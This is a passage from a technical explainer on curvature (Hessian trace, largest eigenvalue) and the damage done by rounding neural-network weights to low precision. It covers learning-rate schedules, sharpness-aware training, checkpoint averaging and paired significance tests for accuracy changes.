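For the two-weight Hessian, the vector (1, 1) gives 4 − 1.6 − 1.6 + 1 = 1.8, and (1, −1) gives 4 + 1.6 + 1.6 + 1 = 8.2. The other two sign vectors give the same values, so the mean is 5, the trace. A single draw is therefore off by 3.2, or 64% of the trace, and the average of 100 draws has a standard error of 0.32.

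Gaussian entries also work, but for this matrix they would double the standard error. *FAM* (2023), a paper on training flat networks, cites a proof that random signs give the smallest variance. The number of draws needed depends on the network. *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* (2021) estimated a separate trace for each channel of an image classifier and found that the values settled after about 300 draws.

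One can also estimate the trace from loss values alone. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes a method that moves the weights a short way along a random direction, records the loss at 50 points, and fits a parabola. On two test functions with known traces of 0 and 600, the method converged about as fast as the Hutchinson estimator. The user has to choose how far to move the weights, and a poor choice makes the estimate less accurate.

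The trace can be zero even where the loss is curved, because positive curvature in some directions may cancel negative curvature in others. Random errors then leave the loss unchanged on average, to second order, but a particular set of errors can still raise or lower it.

### Finding the largest eigenvalue

Power iteration uses the same product Hv:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
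3. Divide the result by its length to get the new v.
4. Repeat until vᵀHv stops changing.

Each multiplication stretches v most in the direction of the largest eigenvalue, so v gradually turns toward that direction. Starting from (1, 0), the estimate for the two-weight Hessian is 4, then 4.690 after one step and 4.693 after two. The exact value is (5 + √19.24)/2 ≈ 4.693. v converges to about (0.92, −0.40), so the loss rises fastest when the two weights move in opposite directions.

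Convergence is this quick because the other eigenvalue is only 0.31. If the two largest eigenvalues are close together, convergence takes many more steps. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude, which may be negative if training has not ended at a minimum. The library *PyHessian* (2019), which Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used, implements both procedures.

### Rescaling changes the sharpness but not the network

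Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of sharpness can change even when the function the network computes does not. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c, so we can multiply all the weights of one layer by c and divide those of the next layer by c without changing the function.

Its curvature does change. A weight that is c times larger has to move c times further to have the same effect, so the slopes in the first layer are divided by c and the second derivatives by c². In the second layer they are multiplied by c and c². If the layers' traces were t₁ and t₂, their sum is now

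t₁/c² + c²t₂

This grows without limit as c increases. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, there is an equivalent network whose Hessian has a largest eigenvalue as large as we like. Worst-case measures have the same problem. If we shrink one layer until all its weights lie within the permitted distance of zero, the worst-case search can set the whole layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input.

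If two versions of a network make the same predictions on new data, they have the same test loss. A sharpness measure that differs between them therefore cannot by itself explain generalisation. This is an argument against the claim that flat minima generalise better.

### Weighting the trace by the step size

For rounding, the objection has a simple answer if the step size follows the range of the layer. With min–max scaling, multiplying a layer's weights by c also multiplies its step by c. The quantity that predicts the damage is the squared step times the trace, and

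(cΔ)² × (t/c²) = Δ²t

The rounded networks are equivalent too, because every weight keeps the same stored integer.

The two layers in the earlier example have traces of 400 and 50 and steps of 0.02 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if we multiply the first layer's weights by 10 and divide the second's by 10.

| | Trace, layer 1 | Trace, layer 2 | Total trace | Predicted rise, steps follow the range | Predicted rise, steps stay fixed |
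|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before rescaling | 400 | 50 | 450 | 0.0275 | 0.0275 |
| After rescaling | 4 | 5,000 | 5,004 | 0.0275 | 2.08 |

The total trace rises by a factor of 11, even though the network is no more fragile if each layer's step scales with its weights. In that case the step-weighted trace, Σ Δ² tr(H) with one term per layer, stays the same. If the steps are fixed in advance, however, the rescaled network is more fragile, because the weights of its second layer are ten times smaller on an unchanged grid and many more of them round to zero.

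Rescaling a single channel in a layer whose channels share one step, as Meller and colleagues did, can still change the step-weighted trace. When it does, the damage from rounding changes too.

Other papers also combine curvature with the size of the weights. *Hessian-Aware Pruning and Optimal Neural Implant* multiplies the Hessian trace for each group of weights by the group's squared length. *A Scale Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Network Minima* (2019) gives a Hessian-based measure that rescaling the weights does not change. For predicting the damage from rounding to an integer grid, the step-weighted trace has the advantage of appearing directly in the formula for the expected loss.

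### Whether training with rounding ends in flatter minima

Researchers disagree about whether quantisation-aware training ends in flatter or sharper minima than ordinary training. *Sharpness-Aware Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Cai and Zhuang, 2021) argues that low-precision networks are sharper, because a slight change in a full-precision weight can cause a large change in the rounded one. With a rounding step of Δ = 0.25, for example, moving the full-precision weight from 0.374 to 0.376 moves the rounded weight from 0.25 to 0.50.

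This describes the loss as a step function of the master copy of the weights. It does not show how strongly the loss curves when the rounded weights themselves change, and the two sides of the dispute may partly be describing different functions.

As direct evidence, Liu and colleagues plot the loss around a full-precision and a 2-bit ResNet-18, and the 2-bit surface looks much rougher. They also measured the largest eigenvalue by power iteration on 10,000 images. For a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way, it was 71.8 with weights and activations at 4 bits and 60.1 with both at 2 bits, so the 2-bit network was flatter by this measure. Their own training method, which penalises sharpness, reduced these values to 6.3 and 9.5. The published comparison covers only low-precision networks, so it does not show that rounding had raised the eigenvalue.

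Several other papers compare training methods for low-precision networks but don't compare those networks with full-precision ones. In *MEC-Quant* (2025), a new training method lowers the largest eigenvalue of a 2-bit network from 520 to 156. *Error-aware Quantization through Noise Tempering* (2022) reports that adding noise during training tends to lower the worst-case sharpness of low-precision ResNet-18 networks.

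### QGen's measurements

AskariHemmat and colleagues made that comparison in *QGen* and concluded that networks trained with rounding are flatter. They suspect that Liu and colleagues and *SQuAT* reached the opposite conclusion because they ignored the size of the weights, which differs greatly between the networks. On ImageNet, the weights of their full-precision ResNet-18 had a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of 415, compared with 85 at 8 bits, 84 at 4 bits and 78 at 2 bits. With batch normalisation, multiplying every layer's weights by 4.9 (about 415/85) would leave the network's function unchanged but make the curvature about 24 times smaller.

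The study measured sharpness in two ways. One is based on the largest Gaussian noise that keeps the average training loss below a limit, and the other on the largest box in which the worst training loss stays below it. The raw versions divide the squared length of the weights by the squared size of the noise or box, which accounts for the overall scale of the weights. The magnitude-aware versions also move each weight in proportion to its size. Lower scores mean flatter minima.

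The table gives the scores for ResNet-50, with the size of the weights measured from zero.

| Data and precision | Length of weights | Noise, raw | Noise, magnitude-aware | Box, raw | Box, magnitude-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 32-bit | 379 | 7.1 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet, 8-bit | 213 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 7.9 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet, 4-bit | 213 | 24.6 | 16.5 | 181.6 | 18.8 |
| ImageNet, 2-bit | 214 | 173.3 | 17.0 | 182.5 | 24.0 |
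| CIFAR-100, 32-bit | 148 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 8-bit | 80 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 4-bit | 83 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 2-bit | 76 | 29.5 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 8.3 |

On ImageNet, every low-precision ResNet-50 looks sharper than the original under both raw measures and flatter under both magnitude-aware measures. The full study covers 11 combinations of network and dataset at three bit widths, or 33 low-precision networks. Of these, 31 are flatter than their full-precision counterparts under the magnitude-aware noise measure, and 30 are flatter under the magnitude-aware box measure. The counts for the raw noise and box measures are 13 and 21, respectively.

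The exceptions include the 2-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which is sharper on the magnitude-aware box measure. The 4-bit ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and the 2-bit DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, are sharper on both magnitude-aware measures. The weights of the 4-bit CIFAR-10 network have a length of 238, compared with 98 at full precision, whereas all the other low-precision networks have smaller weights than the originals.

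These results are evidence that the two groups of networks differ, but weaker evidence that rounding caused the difference. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the magnitude-aware box score falls from 20.1 at full precision to 17.8 at 8 bits, stays at 17.8 at 4 bits, and falls only to 17.6 at 2 bits. Rounding errors are far larger at 4 bits than at 8, so if they pushed training towards flatter minima, most of the change should appear below 8 bits. Nearly all of the fall in the length of the weights also occurs between 32 and 8 bits. Some other difference between the full-precision and low-precision training runs may explain both.

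The published definition limits the training loss to 0.1, but the ImageNet ResNet-18 networks have training losses above 1 before any noise is added. The researchers must have applied the limit differently to these networks, and the scores depend on how they did so.

Moving each weight in proportion to its size imitates rounding to a floating-point grid. On an integer grid, all the weights in a scale group have rounding errors of similar size, so the step-weighted trace would match integer rounding more closely.

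### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The later papers also disagree. Javed, Le and Salzmann (2025), in *QT-DoG*, argue that rounding the weights during training acts as noise and guides training towards flatter minima. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) illustrates the idea with an artificial loss that has a sharp, a wide and a flat minimum. The sharp minimum has the lowest loss before rounding, but the flat one has the lowest afterwards. The example shows how rounding could favour flat minima, but not how often it does in real networks.

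Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, reach the opposite conclusion for image classifiers tested on pictures in unfamiliar styles. Their evidence on sharpness is again a set of plots, in which a W4A4 network looks sharper than the original. Such plots are weak evidence, because AskariHemmat and colleagues used the same plotting method as Liu and colleagues, also on ResNet-18 but with CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet, and their low-precision networks looked flatter.

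Jiang and colleagues attribute their disagreement with *QT-DoG* to its use of a starting network already trained on ImageNet, which they say leaks information about the test pictures. When they also started from such a network, the accuracy of a 4-bit model on one set of artworks rose from 51% to 77%. The choice of starting network may explain why the two papers disagree about accuracy, but this result does not test which paper is right about sharpness.

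The most detailed measurements come from language models. *WinQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Llama model with about a billion weights at several bit widths and estimated the whole distribution of Hessian eigenvalues. After 80,000 steps, the largest eigenvalues had a magnitude of about 6 at 3 bits, 2 at 2 bits and less than 1 at 1 bit. The share of eigenvalues within 0.001 of zero was 41% at 3 bits, 55% at 2 bits and 63% at 1 bit. At 3 bits, this share was 7% at the start of training.

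By these measures, fewer bits led to flatter regions, but these were not minima. Positive and negative eigenvalues were about equally common, which means training had stalled near saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. Li and colleagues treat this flatness as a defect because it slows training.

Low curvature also does not guarantee that rounding does less damage. Going from 4 bits to 1 bit increased the distance between the master copy and the rounded weights from 16% to 70% of the weights' length, so the squared error grew about 19-fold. The eigenvalues were not weighted by step size, so we cannot tell from them whether the lower curvature made up for the larger errors.

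The largest eigenvalue depends heavily on where the curvature is measured. In one of the paper's experiments, Li and colleagues moved the master copy of a 2-bit model 40% of the way towards its rounded values. The rounded network barely changed, and its loss stayed within 3% of its previous value, but the largest eigenvalue rose by 84%. The eigenvalue therefore cannot describe the sharpness of the rounded network alone.

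## How training settings change the damage from rounding

Two networks with the same architecture can lose very different amounts of quality when rounded to the same grid by the same method, partly because of how they were trained. In 2024, two groups of researchers concluded that language models trained on more text lose more quality when rounded. Later experiments point to the learning rate, the number that scales each weight update, and especially to its fall towards the end of training.

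### The claim that more data increases the damage

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained language models with 30 to 220 million weights on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the finished models with GPTQ, which adjusts the unrounded weights to offset each new error. For a model with N weights trained on D tokens and rounded to b bits, they fitted

rise in loss = C × (D^p ÷ N^q) × exp(−b/k)

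where C, p, q and k are positive constants. The fit accounts for 97% of the variance in the measured rises. The values of p and q were similar, so the damage depends mainly on D/N, the number of tokens per weight.

More data also lowers the loss before rounding, by an amount that shrinks as training goes on. If the part of the loss that depends on data is B × D^(−β), the loss after rounding is lowest when

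D^(p+β) = (βB ÷ pC) × N^q × exp(b/k)

Beyond a certain number of training tokens, further training makes the rounded model worse. This point comes later for larger models and for higher bit widths. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had the most tokens per weight.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, took their models from within single training runs. They used 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from each of six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion weights and up to 206 billion tokens of training. After rounding them to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ, they fitted

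rise in loss = 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × b^5.50)

By this formula, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the rise by 1.44, and doubling the number of weights divides it by 1.17. Rounding to 3 bits instead of 4 multiplies the rise by 4.9, a little more than the factor of about 4 in the trace formula.

If a model is ten times larger and is trained on ten times as much text, the damage from rounding stays roughly the same under the first law but doubles under the second.

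For a model with 7 billion weights and 100 trillion training tokens, the second formula predicts that 4-bit rounding raises the loss by more than 1, which multiplies the perplexity by more than 2.7. This prediction extrapolates to almost 500 times as many tokens as the fitted checkpoints had seen, and it is probably too high. Kumar and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per weight, or 16 trillion in all, and the formula predicts a rise of about 0.4 for that amount of training. On the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Malinovskii and colleagues measured a rise of 0.052 at 4.26 bits. They used a different grid and test text, but these differences are unlikely to explain a factor of eight. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula separately to Llama and Qwen models, so the constants depend at least on the model family.

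The two groups also explain the trend differently. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training stores more information in the weights, so disturbing them does more harm. Ouyang and colleagues observe that weights change less and less between checkpoints, and argue that rounding then pushes them outside their recent range. But a falling learning rate also makes the weights change less.

### The jump when the learning rate falls

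Training usually ends with a much lower learning rate than it had near the start. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run, so the rate falls as the number of training tokens rises. A warmup–stable–decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the learning rate from that of the number of tokens.

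In October 2025, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues published a study of hundreds of checkpoints from six open families of language models. The largest model had 32 billion weights, and the longest run covered 15 trillion tokens. The team rounded the checkpoints to 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the rise in validation loss as a share of the original loss.

The clearest case is SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights that was trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion tokens. The damage from 4-bit rounding grew quickly at first, then stayed roughly level for the rest of the constant phase. When the learning rate began to fall, the damage climbed well above any earlier value. By then the model had been trained on more than 3,000 tokens per weight, about three times the highest ratio in the experiments of Kumar and colleagues.

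The four OLMo 2 models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, were trained with a long cosine decay of the learning rate, followed by a short, steep decay. Damage from 3-bit rounding grew slowly during the first decay and sharply during the second. In two other model families, the damage was less regular but still increased as the learning rate fell. Apertus had large, fluctuating damage from the beginning, and the damage to Amber jumped after a brief spike in its training that the researchers could not explain.

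The training runs for these open models were not controlled experiments. OLMo 2, for example, switched to higher-quality text when its learning rate began to decay steeply, so the new data could have contributed to the jump. The researchers therefore trained their own model with 160 million weights, using one dataset and a constant learning rate. At several points between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, they started a separate branch of the run and lowered its learning rate.

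Damage from 4-bit rounding rose sharply on every branch where the learning rate was lowered, and ended at a similar level regardless of the token count. Each branch shared its history with the run that continued at a constant learning rate, so this is good evidence that lowering the rate caused the increase. Two other rounding methods gave a similar pattern.

### What remains of the data claim

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also repeated Kumar and colleagues' comparison, using models with 70 million and 160 million weights. Under a cosine schedule, the damage from rounding grew with the number of training tokens, as in the original study. Under a comparable warmup–stable–decay schedule, the damage grew more slowly in the smaller model and did not grow in the larger one. The validation loss before rounding was also lower than under the cosine schedule.

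The amount of data alone therefore cannot explain the original trend. The experiment does not show which feature of the cosine schedule matters, since both schedules end at a low learning rate. In the Pythia checkpoints that Ouyang and colleagues used, the learning rate fell throughout training as the number of tokens grew, so the exponent of 0.525 combines the two effects.

A newer study has a similar complication. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 60 million weights on 12 to 192 billion tokens and found that 4-bit rounding did much more damage to the models trained on the most tokens. But they also retuned the peak learning rate for each amount of data, lowering it from 0.001 for the shortest run to 0.0003 for the longest. Their other experiments show that a lower peak rate increases the damage, so the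 extra data may not account for all of it.

The amount of training data may still affect the damage. Damage rises early in training, and it rose slightly during the constant phase of the 160-million-weight model's training. It also kept growing in the 70-million-weight model under the second schedule. At the same token count, a smaller model has seen more tokens per weight, so any effect of data should appear in smaller models first.

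For models trained with similar cosine schedules, a longer training run is a reasonable sign that rounding will do more damage. The evidence is too weak to forecast the damage to future models from their token counts, because developers can also change the schedule.

### Whether sharper curvature causes the jump

The Hessian trace rose with the damage during the decay. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's 25 largest eigenvalues for the 160-million-weight model. Only the largest rose early in the constant phase, but all 25 rose during the decay. The trace formula depends on the sum of the eigenvalues, so it would predict much more damage during the decay than early in the constant phase.

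One reason to expect this is that a high learning rate can keep training out of sharply curved regions, and lowering it lets the weights enter them. If the loss has curvature λ in some direction, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηλ. When ηλ is greater than 2, the weights overshoot by more each time and leave the region. For the two-weight Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is 4.69, the learning rate has to stay below about 0.43.

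This limit may not hold exactly for language models, which train on small random batches with more complicated update rules. But in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found a matching pattern in SmolLM3 and Apertus, where an indirect measure of sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose once the learning rate started to fall. They argue from this timing that the decay causes the sharpening, but they study the damage from later fine-tuning, not from rounding.

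To cause the jump, either the loss's curvature or the rounding errors must have grown, or the errors must have lined up differently with the curvature. If the loss were exactly quadratic, its curvature would be the same everywhere, so independent errors of a given size would raise the loss by the same average amount before and after the decay.

The gradient also grows near the end of training, which could make rounding more harmful through the first-order term. To test this, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a second model with AdamC, an optimiser designed to suppress this growth. The gradient's spike shrank, but rounding did almost the same damage, so the size of the gradient is probably not the main cause.

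Runs with different peak learning rates are further evidence that curvature affects how much rounding raises the loss. Models trained at higher rates had a Hessian with a smaller trace and a smaller largest eigenvalue. GPTQ moved their weights further from the original values, but their loss rose less.

Larger weights could explain some of that pattern, since scaling up a layer can increase its rounding errors and reduce its trace without changing the damage. But the damage fell in these runs, so the lower sensitivity more than offset the larger errors. The study measured the ordinary trace rather than the step-weighted trace, which would show how much of the improvement comes from second-order curvature. It therefore gives stronger evidence that the learning rate affects rounding damage than that curvature is the reason.

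### Raising the learning rate and shortening the decay

A higher peak learning rate can reduce the damage with little or no increase in full-precision loss. In the controlled runs of Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, peak rates of 0.001 and 0.003 gave similar validation losses at full precision, but the model trained at 0.003 had a lower loss after rounding to 3 or 4 bits. Higher rates also led to less damage when they trained OLMo 2 7B at four learning rates for 250 billion tokens and then lowered the rate over another 50 billion, although the damage was smaller overall in these runs.

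Increasing weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, also reduced the damage among models with similar losses, but it had a smaller effect than the learning rate.

Watts and colleagues varied the peak learning rate. For their 60-million-weight models trained on 192 billion tokens, a peak of 0.0003 gave the lowest loss before rounding, but the damage from 4-bit rounding kept falling up to 0.003, the highest rate they tried. They also varied the length of the final learning-rate decay. A decay lasting 20% of training gave the best model before rounding, but a 10% decay gave a better 4-bit model.

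The damage from rounding evidently depends on earlier parts of training as well as on the final learning rate. In one comparison by Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues, a cosine schedule with a high peak led to a lower loss and less rounding damage than warmup–stable–decay schedules with lower peaks, even though its learning rate had dropped below theirs before the end of training.

### Training for flatness

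Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient and move the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the loss.
2. Compute the gradient again at this new point.
3. Return to the original weights and update them using the second gradient.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradient calculations per update instead of one, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training. Watts and colleagues reduced the extra compute by using SAM only while the learning rate was falling.

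In May 2026, researchers reported a test on OLMo-2-1B, a language model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained two copies for another 50 billion tokens each, one with SAM and one with AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models. They then rounded both copies' weights to 4 bits.

| Score | AdamW, original | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, original | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
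| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

After rounding, the AdamW model scored 4.3 points below its original score of 43.2, while the SAM model scored 2.6 points below that same AdamW score, a 40% smaller drop. About 80% of SAM's advantage after rounding comes from GSM8K. On the other nine benchmarks, the drop from the original AdamW score is 2.3 points with AdamW and 1.9 with SAM, a 17% reduction. With only one model per optimiser, it is hard to say how much of the difference would reappear in another run.

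The evidence from the smaller models is broader. With 60 million weights and 24 billion training tokens, SAM cut the rise in loss caused by 4-bit rounding from 0.14 to 0.08. In the longest runs, it cut the rise by a factor of two to three. Using SAM only for the last 10% of training also reduced the damage and took about 10% more computation.

Watts and colleagues examined whether lower curvature explains such gains, but only for fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on computer code and measured the curvature in the direction the weights had moved. It was lower in models trained with SAM. The second-order formula usually overestimated the rise in loss, especially for models trained for a long time with AdamW. Rounding moves the weights in other directions, so these measurements do not establish why SAM models withstand rounding better.

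Their experiment with random noise is more relevant. They added Gaussian noise to each layer, scaled to the length of its weight vector, and the SAM models again lost less. The noise had the same relative size in both kinds of model, so SAM must have made the loss less sensitive to it. Rescaling a layer also does not affect this test, because the noise grows with the weights.

The noise in the experiment was 0.9% to 2.5% of the length of the weights. Even with the best range, rounding Gaussian weights on a uniform 4-bit grid gives an error of about 11% of their length. The experiment therefore supports the curvature explanation only for disturbances much smaller than those from 4-bit rounding.

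In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (October 2026), Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues found smaller gains. They continued training two small language models with 15 optimisers, then rounded them to 4 bits with AWQ, a method that rescales the weights according to the size of their inputs. The table compares Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, with FP-SOMA, a sharpness-aware version of it.

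| Model and optimiser | Original perplexity | 4-bit perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| Pythia-70M, FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
| GPT-2 small, Muon | 22.96 | 23.87 | 3.98% |
| GPT-2 small, FP-SOMA | 23.07 | 23.86 | 3.42% |

FP-SOMA produced a Pythia-70M model that was slightly better after rounding. On GPT-2 small, the rounded models were equally good, and FP-SOMA's percentage increase in perplexity was smaller only because its perplexity was worse before rounding. Sharpness-aware training also helped AdamW on Pythia-70M, reducing the increase from 11.12% to about 10.4%, but it did not help plain gradient descent.

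The study by Geetika and colleagues differs from the OLMo experiment in several ways that could explain the smaller gains. Pythia-70M received only about 0.4 billion further tokens, compared with 50 billion for OLMo. The two studies also used different rounding methods and measures of quality. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time.

### Averaging checkpoints

At a high learning rate, the weights fluctuate from one update to the next. Lowering the rate or averaging several checkpoints from the same run reduces these fluctuations. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-weight model at a constant rate and averaged sets of five checkpoints saved 500 updates apart. Before rounding, the averaged model was worse than models whose learning rate had decayed, but after rounding to 3 bits, it had a lower loss than all of them.

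Averages of separately trained models can also withstand rounding well. For the larger OLMo 2 models, the developers ran the final decay several times with different data and averaged the results. Rounding to 3 bits damaged the averages less than it damaged any of the models that went into them. SmolLM3's released version combines two checkpoints from different stages of its later training, and rounding also damaged it less than either checkpoint.

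Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Weight Averaging Mechanism in LLM Training for Post-Training Quantization*, describe averaging as a trade-off. Older checkpoints help to cancel random fluctuations but lack the most recent progress. Suppose a checkpoint of age d has share w_d in the average, with d = 0 for the newest. The average age is Σ d × w_d, and if the fluctuations are independent and equally large, the average keeps a fraction Σ w_d² of their variance. For ten checkpoints:

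| Averaging scheme | Average age, in checkpoints | Noise variance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Newest checkpoint only | 0 | 100% |
| Shares that fall linearly with age | 3.0 | 12.7% |
| Equal shares | 4.5 | 10.0% |

The researchers trained models with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights and compared six ways of dividing shares among checkpoints, from equal shares to ones that moderately favour newer checkpoints. Favouring newer checkpoints tended to give a lower perplexity at 4 bits, but equal shares tended to do better at 2 bits. This pattern held for all three model sizes, with both GPTQ and AWQ.

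In their model of rounding, the error grows with the squared length of the weight vector. Random fluctuations add to that squared length, so averaging them out reduces the error even if the curvature does not change. The error at b bits is also proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1)², which makes it 25 times larger at 2 bits than at 4. At 2 bits, the reduction from averaging outweighs the recent progress lost by using equal shares. The theory relies on idealised assumptions, such as randomised rounding and a single scale for the weights, whereas the experiments used ordinary rounding with separate scales for groups of 128 weights.

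Averaging also lowered the curvature. The table shows results for the 125-million-weight model before rounding.

| End of training | Perplexity | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|
| Constant learning rate | 35.58 | 1,605 |
| Learning rate lowered to zero | 31.38 | 1,859 |
| Constant rate, checkpoints averaged | 31.79 | 1,385 |

The averaged model nearly matched the decayed model's perplexity, and its trace was about 25% lower. In the largest model, averaging gave a lower mean perplexity over 2, 3 and 4 bits than either of two decay schedules, and its advantage was greatest at 2 bits. Smaller rounding errors and lower curvature could both have contributed, and Wang and colleagues' experiments do not separate their effects.

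### Choosing a checkpoint to round

Someone choosing between checkpoints should compare their losses after rounding, because the checkpoint whose loss rises least may have had a higher loss to begin with. In the last table, the model trained at a constant learning rate has a lower trace than the one trained with a decaying rate, but its loss before rounding is 0.126 higher. Rounding would have to raise its loss by at least 0.126 less than it raises the other model's for its final loss to be as low.

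If several checkpoints are available, the candidates should include the final one, an average of late checkpoints and any released versions from before and after each stage of later training. In SmolLM3, training on longer texts reduced the damage from 3-bit rounding, a later stage of reasoning training increased it considerably, and the stages after that reduced it again.

The comparison should use the intended bit width, grid and rounding method, since the best averaging scheme at 4 bits may not be the best at 2. It should also report each task separately. At 4 bits, the AdamW version of OLMo-2-1B lost a tenth of its average score over ten benchmarks but half of its score on school mathematics.

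## Measuring the change in accuracy

A small drop in a benchmark score after rounding may be chance. To tell, run the original and rounded networks on the same questions and compare them one question at a time:

1. Use the same questions, prompts, scoring rules and software for both networks.
2. Record the change in average loss as well as the change in accuracy.
3. Count the right answers that turn wrong (b) and the wrong answers that turn right (c).
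4. Run the original network a second time and count how many answers change without any rounding.

Suppose a network answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. Rounding its weights makes 30 of those answers wrong and corrects 20 others. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, but 50 answers have changed.

McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those 50 answers. If rounding were as likely to correct an answer as to spoil one, they would split like coin tosses, and

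z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c) = 10 ÷ √50 ≈ 1.4

Chance alone would produce at least 30 spoiled answers out of 50 about 10% of the time, so this result is weak evidence that the network got worse. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 0.4.

Treating the two scores as independent samples would make the test far less sensitive. The standard error of the difference would be 2.1 points instead of 0.7, because it would include the luck of drawing easy or hard questions, which affects both networks equally. In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

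Even so, detecting a small drop requires a large test. If the true rates matched those in the example, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 3,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Questions that never flip use compute but add no information. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, cut a 12,032-question test almost in half by removing the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. The shorter test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit rounding.

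The second run of the original model matters because answers can change without rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unrounded Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the answers flipped. Changing the hardware or software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, though accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 points.

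The effects of software bugs can also be mistaken for the effects of rounding. In the same study, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The researchers attribute the drop to a bug in the program that ran the model, because the drop was much smaller in a different program.

### Why answers change more than accuracy does

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared six ways of rounding the weights of the Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks stayed within two points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

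The flips nearly balance because a network is usually less confident in its wrong answers, so a small disturbance can change them more easily. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap in probability between Llama 2 70B's top two options averaged 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of this model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

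If a network got 600 of 1,000 answers right, those rates would make 30 right answers wrong and change 53 wrong ones. If a third of the 53 landed on the correct option, the network would gain about 18 right answers, for a net loss of 12. Accuracy would fall by only 1.2 points even though 83 answers had changed. Dutta and colleagues note that more than a third usually land on the correct option, which would make the net loss smaller still.

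Accuracy alone puts only loose limits on the number of flips. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proves that if two models both score 60%, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The flip count measures how much a model's behaviour changed, but a high count does not prove that the model got worse. The change in accuracy depends on the difference between b and c. In tests by Kübler and colleagues, one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which also rounded the attention calculation and its stored intermediate values, flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain.

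Flip counts from different papers may not be comparable. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including these changes would raise their counts by 20% to 40%. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) counts every position in a text where the most probable next token changes.

Felicio measured 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models and found that flips rise roughly with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output probabilities. A small error in the weights shifts the top token's lead in proportion to the size of the error, while the divergence grows with the square of that size. Under the uniform noise model, one extra bit should therefore cut the divergence to a quarter but only halve the number of flips. For rounding to nearest, the square-root relation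 held from 8 bits down to about 3, but at 2 bits nearly every token changed.

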